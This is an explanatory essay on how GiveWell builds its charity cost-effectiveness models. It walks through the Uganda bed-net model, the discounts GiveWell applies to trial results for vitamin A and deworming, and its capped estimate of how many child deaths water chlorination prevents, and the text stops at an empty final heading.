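# GiveWell's cost-effectiveness method and the evidence it needs

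## How GiveWell builds a charity model

GiveWell is an American non-profit organisation that looks for health and anti-poverty programmes in which an extra dollar does the most good, publishes the research behind its choices and directs donors' money to those programmes. In its 2025 "metrics year", which ran from February 2025 to January 2026, it directed $427 million through 128 grants, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*. Malaria took 39% of the money and vaccination 12%; the rest went to malnutrition, clean water, vitamin A, iron and smaller areas. The Top Charities, the four programmes for which GiveWell sees the strongest evidence, received 29%: mosquito nets from the Against Malaria Foundation, seasonal malaria medicine from Malaria Consortium, vitamin A supplements from Helen Keller Intl and cash incentives for infant vaccination from New Incentives. It was the first year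 in which most of the money went to other programmes. GiveWell attributes the shift to the Top Charities' funding needs that year, not to a loss of confidence in them.

GiveWell's grants are growing fast, and in September 2026 it expected the year's total to approach or exceed $1 billion. A large part of that comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), historically the largest donor to the programmes GiveWell recommends. Coefficient Giving had already committed $1 billion for 2026, and it has added $3.5 billion for 2027–2028, with $2 billion of the new money set aside for malaria (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

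GiveWell estimates that its 2025 grants will save about 86,000 lives. It can't count these lives directly because nobody can tell, for example, which children who sleep under a mosquito net would have died without it. The estimate comes from cost-effectiveness models, which GiveWell builds for most of its grants.

### From a net to a life saved

Delivering a net costs about $6. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the cost of saving a life with nets at about $5,500, averaged across grants from 2022 to 2024. That is roughly 900 nets for each life saved, and a model has to explain why it takes that many.

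Charities have often ignored the gap between delivering a net and saving a life. GiveWell's statement of its approach (2017, still updated) quotes the philosopher Peter Singer on a campaign that equated one $10 net with one life. The economist Jeffrey Sachs made a more careful estimate that a hundred delivered nets save one child a year for five years, or $200 a life, but he did not say how many of the delivered nets people used. GiveWell relied on published estimates until 2011, when it found errors in one that had put the figure off by a factor of about 100. It has done its own analysis since.

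Four ideas recur in that analysis. A randomized controlled trial (RCT) assigns a programme by chance, such as by giving nets to some villages and not others, so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the programme. A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies of the same question. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the programme or the grant. For example, a child who would have slept under a net anyway gains nothing from a second one. A point estimate is a single best guess, such as 51%, with no range around it. Because GiveWell wants the expected amount of good, each point estimate should in theory be the average of the values it thinks possible, not the most likely one.

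Most of the models boil down to three quantities, as GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* explains. The burden is how much harm a problem does, the effect is the share of that harm that the programme prevents, and the cost is what it takes to reach people. In outline:

value per dollar = (burden × effect × people reached ÷ cost) × adjustments

GiveWell then divides the result by its cash benchmark, the value of giving a dollar directly to a poor household. A programme at "10x" does ten times as much good per dollar as giving cash directly.

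GiveWell usually analyses one programme in one country or region rather than a whole charity. GiveWell (2021) illustrates why with two grants it made to Malaria Consortium in March 2024. In the Nigerian state of Borno, a full course of medicine cost $6 per child and saving a life cost about $3,500, while in Togo the figures were $12 and $6,500. An average across the charity would have described neither place, and it would have misled a donor whose money arrived after the cheaper opportunity was fully funded.

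### A net campaign in Uganda, line by line

The best public example is the simplified model of a net campaign in Uganda in GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023). An earlier version, in GiveWell's paper on uncertainty, had a final estimate of 18x, but two of its rows are inconsistent. At $22 a child, $1 million would reach about 45,000 children, but the table lists 65,838. GiveWell warned in a footnote that it had copied part of the table from a model not yet public. In the public version, the rows are consistent and the final estimate is 15.5x.

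In the table below, the first two columns are GiveWell's and the third multiplies the rows through.

| Row | Best guess | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Grant (arbitrary size) | $1,000,000 | |
| Cost per additional child under five sleeping under a net | $22.15 | about 45,000 children |
| Years of effective protection per net | 2.0 | about 89,000 child-years |
| Yearly death rate from malaria and associated causes, without nets | 0.64% | about 570 expected deaths |
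| Reduction in those deaths under a net | 51% | about 290 deaths averted, at $3,400 each |
| Moral weight of one such death averted | 116 | about 34,000 units of value, or 10x cash |
| Share of the main benefits that these deaths make up | 59% | 17x |
| Other benefits and downsides | +38% | 24x |
| Factors specific to the charity | −4% | 23x |
| Other funders' money drawn into nets | −0.19% | 23x |
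| Other funders' money displaced from nets | −32% | 15.5x |

GiveWell calculates the cost row from four inputs. A net costs $4.25 to deliver, excluding the government's in-kind contributions. GiveWell assumes that households use 63% of the nets, that 1.8 people sleep under each and that 17% of the population is under five. Dividing $4.25 by the product of those three numbers gives a cost of about $22 per child under five covered. At that rate, a million dollars delivers about 235,000 nets. Households use about 148,000 of them, covering about 267,000 people, of whom 45,000 are under five. The model counts the deaths averted among older people further down.

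Outsiders cannot recalculate the $4.25 because GiveWell does not have permission to publish the prices the charity expects to pay or the delivery costs of the Global Fund, the large international funder that pays for much of the distribution. The 63% is public, but it relies on an adjustment that GiveWell estimated without a calculation. GiveWell started from about 70% usage in the trials and reduced that by a tenth because it expected less use in a mass campaign, where nobody visits households afterwards to encourage it.

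GiveWell's estimate of two years of protection comes from studies of how nets wear out. Compared with the nets in the trials, one common brand gives 0.98 of a year's protection in its first year, 0.77 in its second and 0.52 in its third, a total of 2.27 years. GiveWell lowers this to 2.0 years to account for less durable brands and for households that still have usable old nets.

GiveWell takes the death rate from the Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates deaths by cause for every country, and then adds 0.75 deaths for each death from malaria. It reasons that malaria weakens children who then die of something else, and that malaria programmes have often reduced child deaths by more than malaria alone could explain. GiveWell calls the 0.75 a highly uncertain best guess, but it accounts for three sevenths of the deaths in the resulting total.

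The 51% has the strongest evidence of any row. It is based on a 2018 meta-analysis by Pryce and colleagues, which covers 23 studies. In the five that compared nets with no nets and counted malaria cases, nets reduced cases by 45%. GiveWell uses the reduction in cases to estimate the reduction in deaths, then adjusts for insecticide resistance in mosquitoes and other factors. The final figure can be higher than 45% because it describes a child who sleeps under a net, while only about 70% of people in the trials slept under theirs.

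So far the model includes only averted deaths of young children. GiveWell values each one at 116 units, where one unit is the value of doubling a person's consumption for a year, so that it can compare the benefits with those of cash. It then adds deaths averted among older people and higher incomes in later life, which make up 9% and 32% of the main benefits. Averted deaths of young children make up the remaining 59%, so dividing their 10x by 0.59 gives the 17x in the table.

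The last four rows are percentage corrections. The first, +38%, covers effects that GiveWell finds hard or impossible to estimate precisely. The largest deduction, −32%, is for funging, the chance that other funders would have paid for the nets. These are two of the least measurable numbers in the model. Together they lower the final multiple by only about 6% (1.38 × 0.68 ≈ 0.94), but a change in either would move it considerably.

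GiveWell's final cost per death averted is about $5,000, up from an initial $3,400, even though the multiple of cash rises from 10x to 15.5x. Both figures rise because the final estimate includes income gains and other benefits, which add value without averting deaths, and accounts for displaced funding, which reduces the number of deaths the grant itself prevents.

The structure of the model can also vary. An older and fuller spreadsheet, *Long-lasting insecticide-treated net (LLIN) distributions*, used a different method for the same campaign. It started with a 17% reduction in child deaths from all causes, also from Pryce and colleagues, and adjusted it because malaria causes a larger share of child deaths in Uganda than it did where the trials took place. Before adjusting for other funders, it estimated that $174,430 of total spending would avert 47 deaths of young children, or about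 $3,700 per death averted, which is close to the newer estimate of $3,400. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both estimates use the same meta-analysis and the same source for the malaria burden, so they could share the same errors.

In December 2024 GiveWell recommended $96 million for nets in Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria and Zambia. The Nigerian example in GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, a more recent model than Uganda's, adds a row that deducts 22% of the children reached because they would have slept under a net anyway. The Uganda model instead assumes that people would find nets elsewhere about as often as they did in the trials, roughly 5% to 10% of the time. Both models end at 15x, but the Nigerian figure is only 6x after the first stage, which counts young children's deaths. Later rows raise the Ugandan figure by about half and multiply the Nigerian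 one by two and a half, so two programmes with the same final multiple can depend on trial evidence to quite different degrees.

### Why the terms multiply

Each row in the core of the model is a rate applied to the quantity above it. Children times years gives child-years, child-years times deaths per child-year gives expected deaths, and expected deaths times the share prevented gives deaths averted. These numbers have different units, so they can't be added meaningfully. Multiplying them also makes the result zero if any factor is zero, which matches how aid works. Even a cheap, perfectly effective net prevents no malaria deaths if there is no malaria or the net stays in its packaging.

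An error of a given percentage therefore has the same effect on the result whichever input it is in. If the true effect were half of 51%, the result would halve, as it would if the death rate or the years of protection were half as large. Careful analysis of the trials can't make up for a bad guess about usage.

Errors also compound. If four rows are each too favourable by a factor of 1.2, the final estimate is too high by a factor of 1.2 to the fourth power, or about 2.07. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, they partly offset one another, and four typical errors of 20% combine into an error of about 40%. But the errors are probably not independent. GiveWell suspects that trials tend to involve well-run programmes in suitable places, which would push several rows in the same direction.

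Sources for the burden row can disagree widely. In a blog post more than nine years ago, GiveWell noted that the World Health Organization estimated 394,000 malaria deaths in Africa for 2015, while the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which produces the Global Burden of Disease estimates, put the figure at 629,945, or 1.6 times as many. Dividing the Ugandan death rate by 1.6 would lower the simplified model's result from 15.5x to 9.7x. GiveWell now draws on several sources for this row, and on the 2024 grant it conceded that it does not deeply understand why they differ.

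Benefits that the model adds to the total affect the result less than factors it multiplies. If nets did nothing for later income, the Ugandan result would fall by 32%, to about 10.5x. The simplified table obscures this difference because it expresses the added benefits as fixed shares of the total, so they scale with the deaths. In the older, fuller spreadsheet, GiveWell calculates income gains from how common malaria infection is, so an error in how often malaria kills doesn't affect them. With that method, the 1.6-fold disagreement would lower the result to about 11.5x.

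### How rough the result is, and what else counts

GiveWell calls estimates that rest on limited information "extremely rough". It rounds its published costs per life saved up to the nearest $500 because it does not think its models are precise enough to show differences of a few hundred dollars. In the old blog post, GiveWell said that it did not regard its estimates as literally true, and that it was unsure whether two charities really differed when their estimates were within a factor of two or three.

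That rule of thumb is hard to reconcile with a firm threshold. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered grants that it estimated at 8x its benchmark or more, and the average dollar it granted was estimated at about 16x, according to GiveWell (2026). The locations in the December 2024 net grant ranged from 9x to 19x. By the older standard, a location at 9x can't be distinguished from one that just misses the threshold. A funder still needs a cutoff, and a model this coarse can separate 16x from 2x, which is most of what GiveWell needs from it, but it is much less useful for ranking programmes that have all passed.

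GiveWell says it is nervous about how much of the benefit of nets comes from later income, for which the evidence is speculative. It also admits it has paid less attention to checking whether its predictions for net grants came true.

For these reasons the multiple is the most important consideration in a grant decision, but not the only one. GiveWell also considers the strength of the evidence, the organisation's track record, whether experts it trusts are enthusiastic about the programme, and whether the case makes sense without the numbers. The notes in its main workbook add urgency and quality of implementation. GiveWell deliberately leaves some considerations out of the model, such as a charity's ability to cope with unexpected events or the value of waiting before committing money. In the 2024 net grant, for example, GiveWell made the money for Ituri, a Congolese province with very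 high malaria mortality, conditional on someone else paying to deliver the nets.

GiveWell does not always convert such judgements into multiples of cash, because it thinks several separate perspectives protect better against a single bad assumption. This makes it harder to treat programmes consistently, and GiveWell concedes that it has no fully formed view of how to apply qualitative arguments evenly across them. For nets, it spent considerably less time on these arguments than on the model, so in practice it still relies mostly on the model.

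To fill those rows, GiveWell first discounts a trial result to reflect doubt about whether it is true. It then adjusts the result for the place where the charity works and uses monitoring data to judge how much the charity delivers. Next, it values deaths and income on one scale, accounts for what other funders would have done, deals with the remaining uncertainty, and looks for errors. The hardest cases are grants for programs that no trial has tested directly.

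## Discounting a trial result for doubt that it is true

A trial can report an effect that is larger than the true one, even for the people who took part in it. Suppose a programme really cuts child deaths by 10%, and a trial of it is so small that chance typically shifts the result by ten percentage points in either direction. By the usual statistical convention, the researchers can claim a benefit only if they measure a cut of about 20% or more, so any trial that allows that claim reports at least double the true effect. Statisticians call this exaggeration a Type M error (M for magnitude). *A systematic framework for assessing discounts*, a guide by the charity adviser Founders Pledge for its own researchers, prescribes a correction for this error in every RCT.

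Selective reporting makes the problem worse. Trials with disappointing results are less likely to reach a journal, and researchers who measure many outcomes can emphasise the best ones. Pre-registration, where researchers declare in advance what they will measure, limits this, but it was not standard in the 1980s and 1990s. A result is also more doubtful if the study did not assign treatment at random, because the treated and untreated groups may have differed from the start. Nobody can check whether the size of an effect makes sense without knowing how the treatment works, and a result that nobody has repeated may be a fluke. An evaluator that funds the programmes with the highest estimates adds another bias, which economists call the optimizer's curse, because some of those estimates are high only by luck.

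GiveWell combines all these doubts in one multiplier, which it calls an internal validity or replicability adjustment:

effect used in the model = published effect × share kept

SoGive, another charity evaluator, defines the share of a published effect to keep by imagining 100 perfect trials in exactly the same setting as the original. The multiplier is the effect researchers would find in a meta-analysis of those trials, divided by the published effect. It does not cover differences between the trial's setting and the charity's, which GiveWell handles with a separate external validity adjustment.

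### How much of each result GiveWell keeps

GiveWell's terms "13% adjustment" and "87% downweight" both mean that 13% of the trial result is kept. The table below always gives the share kept. Except for vitamin A and malnutrition, the figures come from an internal table that SoGive compiled and did not vet for outside use. The two lead figures are SoGive's own, and the others are values GiveWell has used, some several years old.

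| Programme and effect | Main evidence | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cash incentives, on vaccination rates | One RCT | 96% |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | Meta-analysis of RCTs | 95% |
| Mosquito nets | Meta-analysis of RCTs | 95% |
| Salt iodization | Six RCTs | 80% |
| Vitamin A supplements, on child deaths | Meta-analysis of RCTs | 74% |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | Non-randomized studies | "relatively steep" discount |
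| Intelligence (IQ), on income | Observational studies | 39% |
| Lead exposure, on IQ | Observational studies | 25% |
| Deworming, on adult income | One RCT | 13% |

Seasonal malaria medicine is the easiest case. The evidence is a 2012 meta-analysis from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. GiveWell takes the result more or less at face value because it found the trials well conducted and their results reasonably consistent, and because it has a firm idea of how the medicine prevents deaths. The 5% it removed in the older model reflects a general belief that published studies overstate effects more often than they understate them.

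GiveWell's spreadsheet *Setting the VAS internal validity (IV) adjustment* confirms that the "74% adjustment" for vitamin A keeps 74% of the effect reported in the trials. GiveWell previously kept 85%. Researchers think the supplements save lives mainly by preventing measles and diarrhoea, but GiveWell estimated that the deaths averted this way would explain only 64% of the effect in the trials. It averaged this figure with the full trial result (100%) to get 82%, then subtracted 7.5 percentage points because most of the trials date from the 1980s and early 1990s, when trial quality may have been lower.

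That calculation still relies heavily on judgment. The 7.5 points are half of the old 15-point discount, and GiveWell calls the even split a rough assumption in its note. GiveWell also calculated a benchmark of 61% by comparing vitamin A with nets and malaria medicine, but gave it no weight. With equal weight on all three figures, GiveWell would have kept about 67%.

GiveWell's *Vitamin A Supplementation* (2024) gives further reasons to doubt the trial result. The reported effect is among the largest GiveWell has seen for any child health programme, yet only about 60% of the children in the trials were deficient in vitamin A. If the supplements helped the other children a third as much, they must have cut deaths among deficient children by almost 40%, which GiveWell finds implausible.

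The choice of published effect matters more than the discount. The Cochrane review of vitamin A gives two estimates of the fall in child deaths, 12% and 24%. The lower one comes from a fixed-effects analysis, which assumes that the true effect is the same everywhere and so gives over 60% of the weight to a single Indian trial of about a million children. That trial found a fall of only 4%, which could have been chance. The higher estimate comes from a random-effects analysis, which allows the true effect to vary between places and gives the Indian trial about 14% of the weight. GiveWell uses the 24% because it thinks the effect does vary, although it has found no convincing explanation for the Indian result. The discount reduces this to about 18% (74% of 24%), which is still about 1.5 times the undiscounted lower estimate.

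In 2024 the statisticians Rachael Meager and Witold Więcek told GiveWell that the review showed signs of substantial publication bias, and that correcting for it would lower the 24% considerably. GiveWell had meant its discount to cover such bias but had never estimated the bias statistically. It has since examined publication bias, as well as the effects on particular diseases and the frequency of doses. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 27* (2026) gives the trials' average effect as 19% and the expected fall in deaths where the programme now works as 1% to 11%, compared with 4% to 12% two years earlier. Those ranges also reflect differences between the trials and today's conditions, so they don't isolate the effect of publication bias. GiveWell still rates its latest vitamin A grant at 25 times its benchmark, partly because it can now direct money to places where the supplements should help most.

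There are no randomized trials of treatment for acute malnutrition, because leaving a control group of malnourished children untreated would be unethical. GiveWell relies instead on non-randomized comparisons, which it thinks may overstate the benefit of treatment. For instance, the untreated children might have been poorer or sicker to begin with, in which case some of their extra deaths were not caused by the lack of treatment.

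SoGive estimates the effect of lead exposure on income by combining lead's effect on IQ with IQ's effect on income. It keeps 25% of the first estimate, mainly because the observational study behind it was small, and 39% of the second, which leaves about a tenth of the original estimate for income. The 39% also adjusts American results for poorer countries, so it is only partly a discount for doubt.

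For deworming, GiveWell keeps 13% of a Kenyan trial's finding that treated children earned about 10% more a year as adults, which leaves a gain of about 1.3%. Nobody has replicated the finding, and the trial's effects on intermediate outcomes such as years of schooling look too small to explain it.

The number of trials explains little of this pattern. GiveWell has kept 96% of the result from one RCT of vaccination incentives and 13% of the result from one RCT of deworming. A payment for vaccinating a child should plainly lead to more vaccinations, and researchers can count them soon afterwards. It is much harder to see how a few years of deworming pills could raise incomes a decade or two later.

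### Why GiveWell does not use a formula

There is a standard way to combine a surprising result with earlier beliefs. In a Bayesian calculation, the analyst first writes down a prior, the range of effects that seems plausible before seeing the trial. The updated estimate is then a weighted average of the prior and the trial result. When both follow a bell curve:

updated estimate = (1 − w) × prior mean + w × trial result

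w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + trial variance)

Variance measures how spread out each set of possible values is, so the trial gets more weight when the prior is vague and less when the trial is noisy.

A GiveWell staff member tried this for deworming in a 2018 working paper, *Deworming replicability adjustment (JS)*. The pooled follow-ups then put the income gain at about 14%, with a 90% range of 4.5% to 23%. The author built a separate prior for each of three ways deworming might raise income: cognition, schooling and weight gain. Studies of cognition suggested an effect on income between −3.5% and 3.7%. With those two ranges, w is about 0.13 and the updated estimate is about 2%, or 14% of the trial result. The same method gave 16% for schooling and 4% for weight gain. The author chose the highest figure, 16%, because only one of the three effects had to be real for deworming to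 raise income.

The answer still depended on judgment and could have been anything from 4% to 16%, depending on which mechanism the author believed in. Oddly, weaker evidence can also lead to a smaller discount. The cognition studies found no clear benefit but were too imprecise to rule one out, so the author kept more of the trial result than if precise studies had found nothing. The paper lists other limits: the formula ignored the quality of the studies, treated the three mechanisms as independent and relied on links to income that the author had not reviewed in depth. The formula's main advantage was that the author could enter new follow-up data and see how much the answer should change.

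GiveWell has tried several methods of discounting the evidence for deworming and found significant limitations in each, according to its *Context on deworming replicability adjustment* (2020). It generally prefers to adjust results informally. GiveWell argues that specifying a prior for every input would take a great deal of time, would still be very subjective, and would require statistical software that many of its readers and some of its staff couldn't follow. It also rejects discounting the final multiple instead of the inputs, because it finds it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether "15 times cash" is.

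The point about subjectivity is only partly convincing. A written prior is also subjective, but a critic can replace it and rerun the calculation. For vitamin A, GiveWell says it has not quantified a prior, so an outsider can't work out how much a new trial should change the 74%. GiveWell accepts that a more formal method might make its models more consistent with one another.

### The dispute over subjective discounts

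The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by how much they improve people's wellbeing, made this objection in *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* (McGuire, Plant and Dupret, 2022), its entry in a contest that GiveWell ran for critics of its work. The Institute cited a second long-term study of deworming, from China, which also found income gains. It argued that GiveWell should therefore lower its 87% discount, and that even a small change would matter. Lowering the discount to 80%, a figure it called a complete guess, raised the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming by 55%.

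GiveWell would keep 20% of the result instead of 13%, which would make the estimated effect about 1.54 times as large (20 ÷ 13). For nets, a change of seven points, from 95% to 88%, lowers the effect by only about 7%. A small difference of opinion therefore changes the result most where the discount is steepest, and the steepest discounts also have the least evidence behind them. The paper's summary gives a smaller increase of 21%, because it combines the smaller discount with an estimate that uses the Chinese study and lowers the income effect by 22% (1.55 × 0.78 ≈ 1.21).

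McGuire and colleagues also accused GiveWell of inconsistency because it took 30% off the evidence that preventing malaria raises later income, but 90% off the deworming evidence. The malaria studies examined decades-old campaigns that sprayed the insecticide DDT in the Americas and Asia, which seem to differ more from handing out nets in Africa than a Kenyan deworming trial does from today's deworming. Both discounts are for external validity, so they don't show that GiveWell judges the truth of studies inconsistently. Most of the 90% also comes from comparing worm infections at the time of the trial with those now, whereas the 30% is a subjective guess. That explains why the numbers differ, but it supports the critics' wider complaint that GiveWell calculates some discounts and guesses others.

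GiveWell's fullest answer is its 2023 paper on uncertainty, which responded mainly to other entrants in the contest. GiveWell conceded that its discounts are subjective and not always consistent, and it promised better guidelines, a central record of assumptions and more peer review. It maintained that making a sceptical judgment about each input is better than taking the data at face value. That seems right for deworming, where accepting the full 10% would multiply the benefit by nearly eight based on one trial. But this argument only supports a large discount and doesn't explain why GiveWell should choose 87% over 80%.

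Other evaluators reach different numbers from much the same evidence. SoGive keeps 7.2% of the deworming result, little more than half of GiveWell's share. SoGive's *Vitamin A Supplementation Intervention Report* keeps 85% of the same 24% effect, to allow for doubt about which of Cochrane's two analyses is right. These differences change the estimated value of vitamin A by about 15% and nearly halve that of deworming.

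Nobody knows the right answer that would settle these differences. GiveWell admits that it does not observe the true effect of deworming on income, so it can't tell whether its discount is too large or too small. It says the same of most of its inputs. Follow-up data may help in some cases. For example, a second trial in a similar place would test the deworming figure directly, but measuring effects on adult income takes decades.

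The discount for any one study depends on how similar studies have fared, which an evaluator can check. GiveWell bases its small deduction for nets and malaria medicine on the general tendency of published results to be too high, and its suspicion of vitamin A partly on the size of the effects other child health programmes have achieved. Where researchers have run few comparable studies, or have never retested the findings, an evaluator has little basis for choosing between keeping 80% of a result and keeping 13%.

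## Water chlorination, from pooled trials to a capped estimate

For drinking water, GiveWell can adjust a surprising trial result using more than a subjective discount. It uses other evidence to calculate an upper limit, which it calls a plausibility cap. If the trial-based estimate is higher than the cap, GiveWell uses the cap instead.

Chlorine kills most of the bacteria and viruses in dirty water that cause diarrhoea, a leading cause of death among young children in poor countries. GiveWell funds two ways of adding it. A chlorine dispenser is a tank beside a communal water point. People turn a valve to put a dose in their bucket before filling it. An in-line device sits on a pipe and treats the water automatically. Before 2020 GiveWell thought chlorination reduced child deaths by around 3%, too little for water treatment to compete with its other programmes. In April 2022 it raised the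 figure to 14%. GiveWell has granted more than $125 million for water quality since 2017, and says most of that followed the change.

### Why single trials missed the deaths

By then, researchers had run dozens of RCTs of water treatment, but they had designed nearly all of them to detect effects on diarrhoea. A young child in the areas where the dispensers operate has about four bouts a year, so even a modest trial can show whether chlorine reduces them. Deaths are much rarer. In the trials that recorded them, about 1.7% of children in the control groups died each year. At that rate, by the standard sample-size formula, a one-year trial needs about 17,000 children for an 80% chance of detecting a 30% fall in deaths, and about 86,000 for a 14% fall. A trial that randomises whole villages needs even more, because children in the same village share many risks.

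Sharma Waddington, Masset and colleagues (2023) argue in *Impact on childhood mortality of interventions to improve drinking water* that it would also be unethical to plan a trial around counting deaths when oral rehydration solution, a cheap treatment for diarrhoea, would save many of the children.

To overcome the problem of size, Kremer, Luby and colleagues (2023) pooled small trials in *Water Treatment and Child Mortality*. They found 52 RCTs in low- and middle-income countries (an earlier draft counted 53) and asked the researchers for any records of deaths. In 25 cases the researchers had not collected the data or no longer had it, nine authors did not reply, and one had died. Of the remaining 17 trials, the team dropped two because of contamination, meaning that control families had received some of the treatment.

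The remaining 15 trials covered 25,300 children, or about 1,700 each. In the treated groups 170 of 11,701 children died, compared with 339 of 13,599 in the control groups. The risk calculated from these totals is 42% lower in the treated groups. Because the trials ran for different lengths of time in places with different death rates, the team instead compared the groups within each trial, which gave an odds ratio of 0.70. The odds are the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors. When deaths are this rare, a 30% fall in the odds is almost the same as a 30% fall in the risk.

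The 95% interval around the odds ratio ran from 0.49 to 0.93, or a 7% to 51% reduction in the odds. Only three of the 15 trials showed a clear benefit on their own.

A funder needs to know the effect in the next place, which may differ from the average of past trials. For a new programme, Kremer and colleagues expected a 25% fall, with an interval that included a 50% rise. In their revised paper, which covers 18 trials, the average fall is 24% to 27%, depending on the statistical method, and the expected fall in a new study is 23%.

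### Doubts about the pooled result

Most of the trials gave families something besides clean water, such as lidded storage containers or lessons in handwashing, and these may have saved some of the children. In the 12 trials that included chlorine, the estimated fall in deaths was still about 31%, but the interval included no effect. Missing trials may also have biased the estimate, since the researchers who kept records of deaths may have been the ones with good results. Standard tests found no sign of this, but with only 15 trials they could easily have missed it. In an earlier version of the paper, the team calculated that correcting for publication bias would cut the effect to 17%.

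GiveWell also helped to pay for the meta-analysis, and two of its authors had ties to Evidence Action, the non-profit that runs the dispensers. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for "A major update in our assessment of water quality interventions"*, Michael Kremer co-founded a charity that later became part of Evidence Action, and Stephen Luby was on Evidence Action's board of advisers. Luby had also worked on six of the pooled trials and Kremer on two. The authors declared no financial interest in the results, and a parent is far less likely to misreport a child's death than a bout of diarrhoea. Still, GiveWell had good reason to seek outside review, given these ties and its own role in funding a study of a programme it might support. It commissioned one review from an expert on water trials and another from a statistician.

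Sharma Waddington and Masset (2024) were harsher in a later review, *Evaluation 1 of "Water Treatment and Child Mortality"*. They had "major concerns" about how the team had conducted, reported and interpreted the meta-analysis, and said it fell short of the usual standards of transparency. They had published a competing meta-analysis the year before, so they were not neutral either.

In the competing paper, Sharma Waddington and colleagues pooled 38 tests of water, sanitation and hygiene programmes and found 17% lower odds of child death, with an interval of 8% to 26%. This supports the idea that such programmes save more children than we would expect from the figures for diarrhoea. It is weaker support for chlorine, because the most consistent benefits came from giving households more water, which lets them wash more, and the paper rated none of the studies at low risk of bias.

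### Why the indirect answer is only 3%

GiveWell's old figure came from a short calculation. A Cochrane review found that chlorination reduced diarrhoea in poor countries by 23%, and the Global Burden of Disease project attributed 14.5% of deaths among children under five in the poorest countries to gut infections. If deaths from these infections fall by the same percentage as cases of diarrhoea, then:

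fall in all child deaths = 23% × 14.5% ≈ 3.3%

This is about a quarter of GiveWell's later figure of 14% and about an eighth of the one from Kremer and colleagues. Chance or bias could have inflated the trial results. But the indirect calculation also has a weakness, because it assumes each death has only one cause. A child whom repeated diarrhoea has left malnourished may die of pneumonia, and the burden estimates will then count the death under pneumonia. The calculation therefore leaves out a death that clean water could have prevented.

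Researchers call this wider benefit the Mills-Reincke phenomenon. The evidence for it comes mostly from cities in the United States and Europe that began to filter or chlorinate their water in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. GiveWell's *Water Quality Interventions* (2022) identifies eight relevant studies, and all but one support the phenomenon. Deaths from pneumonia, tuberculosis and other respiratory diseases often fell along with deaths from waterborne ones. In the historical studies of children under five, the median fall in deaths was about 12%, but results ranged from an 8% rise to a 54% fall.

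GiveWell treats these studies as rough support only. They are observational and were not preregistered, and diseases and death rates in those cities differed from those in rural Africa today. Growth data from the modern trials are also of limited help. If diarrhoea kills by causing malnutrition, clean water should improve children's growth, but five of the six trials that measured growth found no improvement. Four of those five also found no effect on diarrhoea, so they were unlikely to show any growth benefit that depends on reducing it.

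The size of the indirect benefit is harder to accept. GiveWell's 2022 estimate for in-line chlorination in Kenya implied that the programme prevented 2.7 deaths from other causes for every death it prevented from gut infection. The equivalent ratio for mosquito nets is only 0.75.

### GiveWell's own selection of trials

Instead of adopting the 30%, GiveWell used only those trials in the same collection that tested chlorine without filtration or other extra water treatment and followed children for at least a year. The one-year minimum tends to exclude small trials, which are more prone to publication bias. GiveWell then weighted each trial by its precision and its similarity to the programmes under consideration.

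Five trials remained. Three large recent ones, which carried 97% of the weight, reported falls in deaths of between 6% and 17%. The pooled result was a 14% fall, with an interval from a 32% fall to a 10% rise, so it was not statistically significant by the usual convention. GiveWell used it anyway. It was already fairly confident that chlorine saves some lives, because chlorine reduces diarrhoea and diarrhoea kills children, and it wanted to use the trials to estimate how many. That is reasonable, since a result can be too noisy to prove that an effect exists and still be the best available guide to its size.

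GiveWell's decision to exclude one more trial is more questionable. *Water Treatment and Child Mortality: Evidence from Kenya* (Haushofer, Kremer and colleagues, 2021) reported that four years of free chlorine from dispensers reduced deaths of children under five by 63%. No other trial was closer to the programme GiveWell was about to fund, but GiveWell left it out because it thought the effect implausibly large. The 63% is hard to believe. GiveWell estimated that clean water could affect the causes of about 69% of child deaths in Kenya, so chlorine would have had to prevent about nine in ten of those deaths.

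However, the result was also imprecise. The estimated fall was 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 2.5. The low end is a relative fall of about 14%, the same as GiveWell's pooled estimate, so the trial doesn't contradict the others. Dropping a study because of its result, when nobody has found a fault in its design, can bias the average. When two outside critics put this trial back, the pooled effect rose from 14% to 19%.

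### The cap, applied to dispensers in Kenya

GiveWell next adapts the 14% estimate to each programme. It first cuts the estimate by about a fifth, to roughly 11%, because some of the trials included other help, such as storage containers. It then adjusts for the share of local deaths linked to dirty water and for how many people use the chlorine. For dispensers in Kenya, these local adjustments lower the figure to 6.1%.

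The last step is to compare the result with the cap:

cap = share of deaths that could be affected × relative reduction in diarrhoea × internal validity adjustment × external validity adjustment

For the share of deaths, GiveWell counts every child death from infection or malnutrition, plus half of those from a miscellaneous group of newborn disorders. In Kenya this comes to 68.6%. GiveWell then assumes that all these deaths fall by the same percentage as cases of diarrhoea. The diarrhoea trials implied a 19% reduction after a correction for biased reporting by parents. GiveWell keeps 90% of that because of other doubts about the trials, and multiplies it by 0.49 to allow for lower use of chlorine in the Kenyan programme. Więcek (2023), in *A few comments on cost-effectiveness of water quality interventions*, sets out the calculation:

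68.6% × 19% × 0.9 × 0.49 ≈ 5.7%

GiveWell's spreadsheet gives 5.6%, and the difference is probably due to rounding in the inputs. Since 5.6% is lower than 6.1%, GiveWell used 5.6%.

The first input matters most. If clean water prevented only deaths from diarrhoeal disease, which account for about 17% of child deaths in Kenya, the same calculation would give 1.4%. The cap is four times as high because GiveWell calculates it by assuming the strongest version of the Mills-Reincke phenomenon, in which chlorine prevents pneumonia deaths as effectively as it prevents diarrhoea.

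GiveWell says that even an effect as large as the cap "requires optimistic assumptions" and that it does not intend the cap as a best guess. But when the trial estimate is higher than the cap, GiveWell enters the cap in the model as the expected effect, which makes it the best guess. If 5.6% is the highest plausible value, the expected effect must be lower.

### Averaging instead of capping

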